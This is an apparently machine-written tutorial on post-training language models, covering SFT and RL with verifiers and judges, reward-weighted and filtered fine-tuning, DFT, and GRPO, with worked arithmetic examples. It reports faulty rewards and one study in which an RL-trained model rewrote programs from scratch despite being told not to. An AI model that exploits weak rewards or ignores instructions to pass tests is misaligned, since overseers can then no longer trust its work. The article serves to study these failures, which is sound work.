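# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiers or judges: what a scalar reward can teach, and when each works

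## Imitation losses, scalar rewards, verifiers and judges

Developers build a large language model in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a huge amount of text, after which it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training then adapts it to tasks such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems and fixing code. Most post-training is either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), and strong systems often go through both. In SFT, the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In RL, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

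Both forms treat the model as a *policy*, which in RL means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model chooses it given the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

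$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Post-training changes $\theta$ to shift this distribution, and SFT and RL differ in what determines the direction of the shift.

### A worked solution against a 1 or a 0

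Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6 − 4?", whose answer is 98. For SFT, someone has to write a solution first. Suppose it runs to 40 tokens: multiplication before subtraction, ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, together 102, minus 4 leaves 98. The SFT loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model assigns to those 40 tokens, each one given the prompt and the earlier part of the solution:

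$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{40} \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

Training lowers this number. If the model gives 39 of the 40 tokens a probability of 0.9 each, they contribute about 0.105 apiece, or 4.1 in total. If it gives the remaining token, such as the "102", a probability of 0.01, that token alone contributes 4.6. The model gets a separate correction at each of the 40 positions, and the correction is largest where it gave the target token the lowest probability. The gradient on the network's raw score for the target token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 at the "102" and 0.1 at each of the other positions.

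The loss doesn't check the arithmetic. If the solution had mistakenly ended in 108, training would raise the probability of 108 in the same way. The loss also gives no credit for a different good solution. With the probabilities above, the model would reproduce this exact text in about 1.6 of 10,000 samples, but it might still reach 98 nearly every time through other solutions.

RL needs no worked solution for the prompt, only a way to score one. The policy produces an *attempt*, one complete answer (papers also call it a rollout, trajectory, completion or episode), and the attempt as a whole gets a *scalar reward*, a single number $r$. In this case $r$ is 1 if the attempt ends in 98 and 0 otherwise. The aim is to raise the expected reward over the policy's own attempts:

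$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert breaks the resulting update into two factors. One is the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens the policy chose, the same kind of quantity that SFT uses. The other is a number that measures how good the outcome was. In the simplest versions, every token of the attempt shares that number. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, computes this number by comparing several attempts at the same prompt.

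Suppose one attempt subtracts first, multiplies 17 by 2 and ends in 34. Another multiplies first, but works out 17 × 6 as 112 and ends in 108. Both get 0, which doesn't show which step failed. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives a similar example in its post *On-Policy Distillation*, where the model learns that its answer was wrong, but not whether it confused the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. A third attempt might also write 112, then subtract 4 incorrectly to get 98. It gets a 1, the same as a flawless derivation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, this attempt is a false positive if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning, but correct if only the final answer matters.

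Because the reward ignores the route, the policy is free to find solutions that nobody wrote down, which is a problem when the route matters too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair buggy programs, in one run by SFT on human fixes and in another by RL with unit tests as the reward. The RL model fixed more bugs, but it tended to rewrite the program from scratch, although the prompt told it not to. The SFT model made small, human-looking edits that often left the bug in place. Their explanation is that the size of an edit is directly visible in the examples, while correctness is only implicit in them. (The human fixes contained code and no reasoning, which may account for some of SFT's weakness here.)

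### Whose text, and how dense a signal

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the usual account: SFT trains on annotated answers, while RL is driven by rewards and learns from the model's own generations. This account combines two differences that Nie (2026) separates in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*: where the text comes from, and what signal the developer applies to it.

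Training is *on-policy* when the text comes from the current policy, and *off-policy* when it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. A batch of the model's own attempts starts on-policy but becomes off-policy if the developer keeps using it after training has changed the weights. Zhao and colleagues caution that the distinction between online and offline RL is slightly different, because it concerns whether data collection continues during training.

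The arithmetic prompt shows why the source of the text might matter. The 40-token solution is correct at every step. A policy prone to writing "17 × 6 = 112" gets no practice at continuing after "112", because no example contains that mistake. According to Thinking Machines Lab, such errors compound, because after an early mistake absent from the examples, each further token takes the model further from anything in its training data. On-policy training includes the text after "112", since the policy itself produces it.

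Density is a separate matter. SFT supplies 40 targets for a 40-token solution. A reward supplies one number per attempt, whether the attempt runs to 40 tokens or 40,000. Either kind of signal can go with either source of text, which makes four combinations:

| | A signal for every token | One score for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text from elsewhere (off-policy) | SFT: the 40 tokens of the worked solution | Score-weighted training on stored answers: each stored solution counts according to its score |
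| The policy's own text (on-policy) | On-policy distillation: a teacher model grades each token of the attempt | GRPO: a 1 or a 0 for the attempt |

Comparisons tend to leave out score-weighted training on stored answers; Thinking Machines Lab, for example, tabulates only the other three combinations. The method has several names. *Offline RL* covers part of it, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general SFT objective with a weight for each example answer, which becomes score-weighted training when the weight is a score. The model still copies tokens, but a single number per answer conveys how good each stored answer is.

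*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that changes the source of the training text and keeps most other things the same. Its method shortens a model's reasoning by sampling eight attempts per question, keeping those that are correct and under 3,500 tokens, and applying SFT to them. With fresh attempts from the current policy at each step, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy held. With a fixed set made by the same sampling and filtering, from as many questions, answers shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. Despite its name, the method belongs beside GRPO in the table, because the policy generates the text and the filter amounts to a reward of 1 or 0 per attempt. The result is good evidence that fresh text matters for shortening answers a model can already get right, but it is less informative about teaching a model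 something it cannot yet do.

### Verifiers and judges

The training algorithm depends little on where the score comes from. Lambert notes that the same methods work whether a model rates subjective quality or a program checks correctness. But the source greatly affects what the policy learns.

A *verifier* is a fixed procedure that checks an attempt against a reference answer, a set of tests or formal rules. A script that compares the last number in the attempt with 98 is a verifier. A *judge* is a model that scores an attempt by opinion, such as a language model that reads the solution and gives it 8 out of 10. A *reward model* is a judge trained on preferences from people or other models to output a score directly. RL that gets its reward from a verifier is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which Gupta and Joshi trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe.

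The literature uses "verifier" more loosely than this. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies it to exact matching, a checker for mathematical expressions, code execution and a small language model that answers YES or NO. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a language model that checks a response against each requirement in the prompt. There is a case for the loose usage if a verifier only has to be repeatable. The small model in *Selective Prediction* always picks its most likely output and runs on fixed hardware, so it nearly always gives the same verdict on the same input.

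A better test is whether anyone can inspect the criterion. A person can read the rule "the last number equals 98", work out what it will return for any attempt, and change it if it misfires. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, but someone can read that code and fix it. A model's criterion is in its weights, and *AutoVerifier* (2026) criticizes checkers built from models because their learned criteria never appear as comparison logic that a developer could edit. The definitions therefore describe how a verdict is produced and do not guarantee that it is right.

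### Border cases

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so they are verifiers under any definition, but they nearly always cover less than the full specification. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it behaves as intended across the program's whole domain. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only strings. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to a string. Across SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the paper's stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%. A language model wrote the stricter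 tests, so some of those rejections may be mistakes, though the first stage kept only tests that the developers' own fix could pass.

Tests can also require more than the specification does. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tasks where a reasonable, correct fix would fail because the tests require a detail that the task description leaves open. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that programmers write the tests in a code contribution to validate that particular change, not to define a standard for every possible solution.

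Human reviewers check for more than tests do, but less consistently. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for bugs and some for code quality problems that no test measured. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. METR adjusted its estimate for this noise, but a policy trained on such reviews would receive rewards without that adjustment.

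A small model that compares a final answer with a reference is harder to classify as a verifier or a judge. Rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On one dataset, having a model recheck the rejected answers raised that share from 84% to 92%. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much wider gap across subjects beyond mathematics. Of the answers that Google's Gemini judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and a trained model accepted 78.7%, although Gemini's judgments can also be wrong.

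A model that compares an answer with a reference has a narrow question to decide, and little room for opinion when comparing "98.0" with "98". But it is still a judge. *AutoVerifier* points out that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on unstated assumptions, and the model uses its own judgment to fill these in. It also fails in ways that a comparison rule does not. Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested that writes out its verdict could mark empty characters or garbled text as correct. Models that only classify were notably more robust.

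A formally checked proof comes closest to a verifier that leaves nothing unchecked. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, regardless of how persuasively the proof is written. This certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the problem into that statement, and if they translate the arithmetic prompt as 17 × (6 − 4) = 34, the kernel will accept a proof of it. Such errors occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements too weak for a proof to be meaningful and statements that are impossible to prove. When a language model does the translation, the reward still includes a judge, one step before the kernel. One such pipeline reached 84.5% precision, so about one in six of the answers it accepted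 was wrong.

A model that marks a prose proof acts as a judge throughout. It decides whether "clearly" hides a gap, whether a skipped case was trivial, and how much detail is enough. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, divides the mark into smaller decisions, but each is still an opinion. Gupta and Joshi report figures for a model that checks answers without a reference, though not specifically for proofs. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker caught fell from 68% to 17%. The checker also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Such errors are hard to discover when the answer is a prose proof. The obvious remedy is to ask a stronger model, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which relies on that comparison, concedes that agreement with the stronger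 model does not establish that either is correct.

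## Using a score inside supervised fine-tuning

Plain SFT gives every example answer the same weight, regardless of quality. If a verifier or judge has scored each answer, the developer can filter the training set by score, weight each answer's loss by its score, or include the score in the model's input along with the prompt.

Suppose a developer has stored four answers to "What is 17 × 6 − 4?", one copy of each:

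| Stored answer | Verifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: full working, ends in 98 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: "98" with no working | 1 | 0.6 |
| C: multiplies first, takes 17 × 6 as 112, ends in 108 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D: subtracts first, ends in 34 | 0 | 0 |

For simplicity, assume the model can give only these four answers and is trained until it fits the data exactly. Plain SFT on all four then gives each a probability of 1/4, so the model is right half the time.

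### Filter, weight or input

A filter drops C and D, and ordinary SFT is applied to the rest. A and B end up at 1/2 each, and the model is always right. In practice the stored answers usually come from the model itself. The developer samples several attempts per prompt, runs the verifier, fine-tunes on the attempts that pass, and often repeats the cycle. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST are versions of this loop. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, groups them as "reinforced fine-tuning". *CUA-Master* (2026) applies the loop to agents that operate a computer. Each of its rounds adds newly verified runs to the training set and restarts SFT from the same base model, because continuing from the previous round's model might let the policy drift.

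A weight multiplies each answer's loss by its score. With the judge's scores, the loss is

$$-\left[\,1.0 \log \pi_\theta(A) + 0.6 \log \pi_\theta(B) + 0.2 \log \pi_\theta(C) + 0 \cdot \log \pi_\theta(D)\,\right]$$

and it is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights: 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 and 0. This is *reward-weighted regression*, which robotics researchers used long before anyone applied it to language models. It preserves the difference between A and B, which the filter throws away. But it also leaves an 11% chance of answer C, because a wrong answer with a small positive score is still something to imitate. Putting five copies of A, three of B and one of C in the training set would have the same effect.

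Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, tested the copying version, which samples attempts in proportion to their quality, on a simulated robot that has to handle kitchen objects in a set order. They pretrained a policy on a mixture of successful and unsuccessful attempts, then fine-tuned it on a small set of better ones. Plain SFT scored 45.6, and sampling by quality scored 58.2. These are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of 8.5 and 6.2, so sampling by quality plausibly helps, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

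The third option is to write the score into the prompt. The training examples become "Score 1.0. What is 17 × 6 − 4?" followed by A, "Score 0.6. What is 17 × 6 − 4?" followed by B, and so on down to D. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss and keeps every answer. When the developer later wants a good answer, they begin the prompt with "Score 1.0."

Putting a score before each answer lets the model train on failures too, but if it fits the data exactly, it gains nothing over training on the filtered set. When the labels come from the verifier, the answers that follow "Score 1" are A and B in equal numbers, just as in the filtered set. The failures can help only if what the network learns under one label affects its answers under another, for example if training on "112" after "Score 0" makes it less likely after "Score 1". Asking for a score higher than any in the data is unreliable, since no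 example shows what should follow.

### A common formula

*DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, describes SFT, filtering and RL with a single expression for the update. As Qin and Springenberg restate it, with the symbols used here:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} G(x,y,r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The coefficient $G$ sets how strongly the update makes token $y_t$ more likely, and a negative $G$ makes the token less likely. $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the text, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Only $G$ and $\mathcal{D}$ differ between methods:

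| Method | Source of the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | A person or another model | 1 |
| Filtered SFT | Usually earlier attempts by the policy | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure |
| Reward-weighted regression | Any stored answers | The score, zero or higher |
| Score-conditioned SFT | Any stored answers, with the score in the prompt | 1 |
| GRPO | Recent attempts by the policy | How far the attempt scored above or below its group's average |

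The formula can make these methods look more alike than they are, because it describes only one step. Over many steps, a stored $\mathcal{D}$ stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas in RL the training text changes with the policy.

### Filtering maximizes a lower bound on reward

Filtered SFT pushes expected reward up, even though expected reward does not appear in its objective. Qin and Springenberg show this with an old argument from the RL literature, based on the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$.

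Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution that produced the stored answers. Multiplying and dividing by it turns the expected reward into an average over those answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\; r(x,y)\right]$$

This step requires that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ could have produced any answer the policy can now give. Call the ratio $u$. It says how many times more likely the answer is now than it was when someone collected the data. Replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$ can only lower the total, provided that no reward is negative:

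$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right] + \text{constant}$$

The constant contains everything that doesn't depend on $\theta$. The remaining term is reward-weighted regression. When the rewards are 1 and 0, only the passing answers contribute, and this term becomes the log-likelihood that filtered SFT maximizes.

The example with four answers shows how close the bound is to the true expected reward. At the start, each answer has a probability of 1/4, every ratio is 1, and the bound equals the expected reward, 0.5. The two also have the same slope there, so the first step of filtered SFT is the same as the first step of RL. After training, A and B each have a probability of 1/2, and both ratios are 2. The expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.85. A policy that gives A 98% of the time and B 2% also has an expected reward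 of 1, since both answers pass, but its bound is only 0.21. If B's probability fell to zero, the bound would be minus infinity.

As the policy moves away from the data, the supervised loss becomes a worse guide to reward, because a low loss requires every stored correct answer to stay likely and a high reward does not. The difference is harmless in this example, since any mixture of A and B earns full reward. It does harm when one way of answering was correct only by luck, because the loss still favors keeping that answer likely.

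Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left gives 1 half the time. Data from random pulls contain equal numbers of each, and filtering for success leaves two right pulls for every left pull. SFT copies that ratio, so the policy pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. Further training on the same data cannot improve the policy. A language model has the same problem when it has two solution methods and one reaches the correct answer only half the time. The answers that pass don't show that this method is unreliable, because the filter has removed its failures.

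One remedy is to collect new data from the improved policy and filter again. The ratio of right pulls to left doubles every round, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 to 0.94. Another remedy, Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), keeps the old data. It multiplies the loss on each kept answer by the answer's probability under a slightly older copy of the policy, divided by its probability under the source of the data. Answers that have become more likely under the policy then count for more, which tightens the bound. In the lever problem, this leads the policy to pull the right lever every time. In longer problems, the weights can become very large or collapse the policy onto a few answers, so the method clips or smooths them.

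Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 1,000 curated reasoning traces. Compared with plain SFT on the same traces, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the easier MATH500, it rose only from 94.4% to 94.8%. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three more correct answers. The method requires the probabilities assigned to the traces by the model that generated them. That model was Google's Gemini, whose probabilities are not public, so Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model's instead. Because of this substitution, the results are encouraging for the method but only weakly test the theory behind it.

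### Plain SFT as a policy gradient

Even SFT with no score at all is equivalent to RL with a peculiar reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by rewriting the gradient for an example answer $y^*$ as an average over the policy's own attempts:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

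The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the attempt copies the example exactly and 0 otherwise. Averaging weights each attempt by its probability, which cancels the denominator, so the two sides are equal. In RL terms, the right side gives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for an exact copy of the example and zero for anything else, including other correct solutions. This implicit reward is higher when the example is less likely. The 40-token solution in the previous section had a probability of about 1.6 in 10,000, so its reward is about 6,100.

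Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and overfitting, and their correction is a one-line change called *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT). It multiplies the loss at each token by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The factor $p$ cancels the $1/p$. For the correct token's logit (the network's raw score before it becomes a probability), the upward push changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

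| Probability of the correct token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes about twice as hard on a token with probability 0.01 as on one with probability 0.5, while DFT pushes about 1/25 as hard. In the worked solution, the model gave "102" a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.9. SFT therefore pushes hardest on "102", while DFT pushes nine times harder on each token the model already predicted well than on "102".

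The table also shows that the implicit reward of 6,100 does not produce a very large update. The push under SFT cannot exceed 1, because the policy would produce the high-reward copy so rarely that the two factors cancel. DFT therefore mainly changes which tokens matter and does less to limit the size of updates. It gives less weight to hard examples, which Wu and colleagues note is the reverse of the widely used focal loss. They argue that models used to underfit their data and now tend to memorize it.

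The DFT paper also compares its method to RL with a verifier, since both give a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The comparison is limited because a verifier rewards any solution that reaches 98, whereas DFT rewards only the stored one.

### Experiments with the corrected loss

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged the results over five benchmarks. DFT beat SFT on all five models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score rose from 15.92% to 18.01% with SFT and to 31.58% with DFT. On the Olympiad problems, SFT lowered the same model's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. The gap remained when they varied the learning rate and batch size, so a badly tuned baseline probably doesn't explain it.

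The quality of the training text mattered about as much as the loss. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and checked for correctness, plain SFT reached 29.16%, nearly what DFT had managed with the original solutions, although this run also made three passes through the data instead of one. DFT reached 38.19% with the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The same model also improved more when trained on its own correct answers. Wu and colleagues sampled four attempts per question and kept the correct ones. On these answers, ordinary SFT reached 23.97% and DFT reached 35.43%, somewhat above a GRPO run at 32.00%. The GRPO run used one small model and only four attempts per question, so the comparison is weak evidence that DFT can replace RL.

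It is less clear that the policy-gradient argument explains these gains. The argument concerns the probability of a whole answer, but the successful method weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues weighted by the probability of the whole answer, as their derivation suggests, accuracy was 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. For the 40-token solution, such a weight would make every update about 6,100 times smaller. Normalizing for length raised accuracy only to 17.21%.

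A simpler explanation is that DFT ignores tokens to which the model gives low probability, and in a mathematics solution many of these are matters of style. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". The model had already learned much of the relevant mathematics in pretraining, so it lost little by not copying the phrasing of the training solutions.

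If this explanation is right, DFT should fail when the surprising token is the one worth learning, and Wu and colleagues report such a failure. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model assigns a low probability to a fact it doesn't know, so DFT hardly teaches it.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same split with different models. On mathematics, DFT again did much better than SFT. On multiple-choice medical questions, the result depended on the amount of data:

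| Average medical accuracy, LLaMA-2-7B (31.38% before training) | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples | 33.37% | 29.19% | 42.03% |
| 30,000 examples | 36.02% | 33.14% | 42.01% |
| 100,000 examples | 35.71% | 38.06% | 39.98% |

With 10,000 examples, DFT left the model worse than before training, but with 100,000 it overtook SFT. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which answers that already have high probability under the policy get more weight, which raises their probability further, until training uses a shrinking part of the data. Their anchored version adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's next-token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty does not help on its own, since adding it to plain SFT with 10,000 examples lowered medical accuracy from 33.37% to 30.95%. The anchored version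 also does not always beat DFT. With 30,000 mathematics examples, it scored 27.18% and DFT scored 27.66%.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the anchored loss on a model with 744 billion parameters. The aim was to train on a small set of curated examples without damaging what the model could already do. The report's ablations paired a weaker anchor with a higher learning rate, so they don't isolate the effect of the anchor.

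Wu and colleagues retested iw-SFT, the rival correction, on their five models. Its average score was lower than DFT's on four of them and higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60% against 37.15%). On LLaMA-3.2-3B it did worse than plain SFT. Wu and colleagues are not neutral, since DFT is their own method, but their results suggest that tightening the bound does not guarantee a better model.

### One-Token Rollout

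A related method, *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025), brings sampling into SFT without generating whole answers. It treats each position in a stored solution as a one-step RL problem. The policy samples 256 candidates for the next token, at a temperature of 1.3 to make unlikely candidates more common. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored token and −0.1 otherwise. The context at each position is the stored solution up to that point, regardless of what the policy sampled earlier. The method averages the resulting policy-gradient losses over the whole solution and updates the weights once per batch of solutions.

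Ming and colleagues trained five base models on 5,000 mathematics solutions. One-Token Rollout beat SFT on all five, by 1.2 to 8.6 points averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on Qwen3-4B, which did badly with SFT; the other four models gained at most 2.9 points. The models also did better on code, by 0.8 to 3.1 points, although the training data contained only mathematics.

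Ming and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT generalizes poorly because its text is off-policy, but a short calculation suggests that the gains may come mostly from giving surprising tokens less weight, as in DFT. If the temperature were 1, a stored token with probability $p$ would match a fraction $p$ of the samples on average. Including the −0.1 for every mismatch, the average update would give a push of $1.1 \times p(1-p)$ on the correct token's logit. This is 10% larger than the DFT push, and a developer can compute it from the stored token without sampling. The higher temperature makes the correspondence with DFT inexact. The text is also still off-policy in the respect that matters most for compounding errors, because the context never includes the policy's own tokens and so the policy isn't trained to continue from its mistakes.

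### Stale answers and discarded failures

In every method here that trains on a fixed set of answers, the policy's typical mistakes change during training, and the set contains no examples of the new ones. Filtering also leaves only positive examples to train on. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a loss with only positive examples encourages the policy to stay close to the distribution that produced them, which limits how far it can improve before the developer has to sample again. Resampling helps but may not be enough. *Agent Q* reports that filtering methods tend to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning, and *CUA-Master* uses RL after its rounds of filtered SFT to get past a plateau.

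The filter also discards most of the attempts the verifier checks on hard problems. Wu and colleagues discarded about 260,000 of the 400,000 attempts they sampled. In the four-answer example, the training set would be the same if every failure had been D and the model had never written "112". The probability of C falls only because the probabilities of A and B rise and the total has to be 1. The hardest problems often contribute nothing to training, because if the model solves a problem 2% of the time and gets four attempts, there is a 92% chance that none passes.

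Giving failures a negative coefficient, so that training lowers their probability, is an obvious fix, but it is dangerous with stored answers. A coefficient of −1 on D adds $\log \pi_\theta(D)$ to the loss. This term is −2.3 when D has a probability of 0.1, −6.9 at 0.001, and has no lower bound. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by suppressing an answer that the policy has long stopped giving, and damage the rest of the model in the process. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the result as catastrophic failure and notes that dropping the negative examples avoids it. The danger is much smaller with fresh attempts, because once the policy stops producing D, D no longer appears in the batch and training stops pushing its probability down.

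## How GRPO turns one score per attempt into an update

Training on fresh attempts aims to raise the expected reward over everything the policy might write. There are far too many possible answers to add up, so the *policy gradient* estimates the slope of the expected reward from a few sampled attempts and their scores. GRPO is one way of computing this estimate.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

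$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. As Lambert points out, this can't be estimated by sampling as it stands, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution. The way around this is the log-derivative identity. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

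$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

The right side is an average over the policy's own attempts, so the developer can estimate it by sampling some attempts, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its score, and averaging the results. Likely attempts need no explicit weighting because they appear more often in the sample. This procedure, with nothing added, is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

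The derivation does not differentiate $r$. The reward is only a number that multiplies a gradient, so it can come from a program that compiles the policy's code, runs the tests and returns 1 or 0. Such a program has no useful slope. Changing the last token of an attempt from 97 to 98, for example, can make the reward jump from 0 to 1. The policy gradient still works because it uses only the score, which also means that the update ignores any message the test program prints about which input failed.

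### Baselines

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and a judge scores the better one 9 and the other 8. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the better answer's logit is +0.5 when the policy gives the better answer and −0.5 when it gives the other. Multiplying each gradient by its score gives updates of +4.5 and −4.0. Their average is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but the update from any single attempt is at least sixteen times as large.

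If we now subtract 8.5 from both scores, the better answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25, and the other gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25. The average is the same as before, and the noise has disappeared. In realistic problems some noise remains, but subtracting a typical score usually removes a lot of it.

The number subtracted is a *baseline*, $b$, and the score minus the baseline is the *advantage*. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1:

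$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the attempt it applies to.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard algorithm before GRPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the expected reward from each position in the text. The value model is usually about as large as the policy. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert puts a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, and PPO may need four of them in memory: the policy, the value model, a reference model and a reward model. GRPO replaces the value model by sampling several attempts at the same prompt and using their average score as the baseline.

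### One step on a group of eight

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 attempts per question, but groups of eight are common in later papers. Take eight attempts at "What is 17 × 6 − 4?", of which two end in 98. The verifier returns two 1s and six 0s. GRPO converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

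The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones add up to zero. Some code uses PyTorch's default standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead. This only rescales the updates by a constant.

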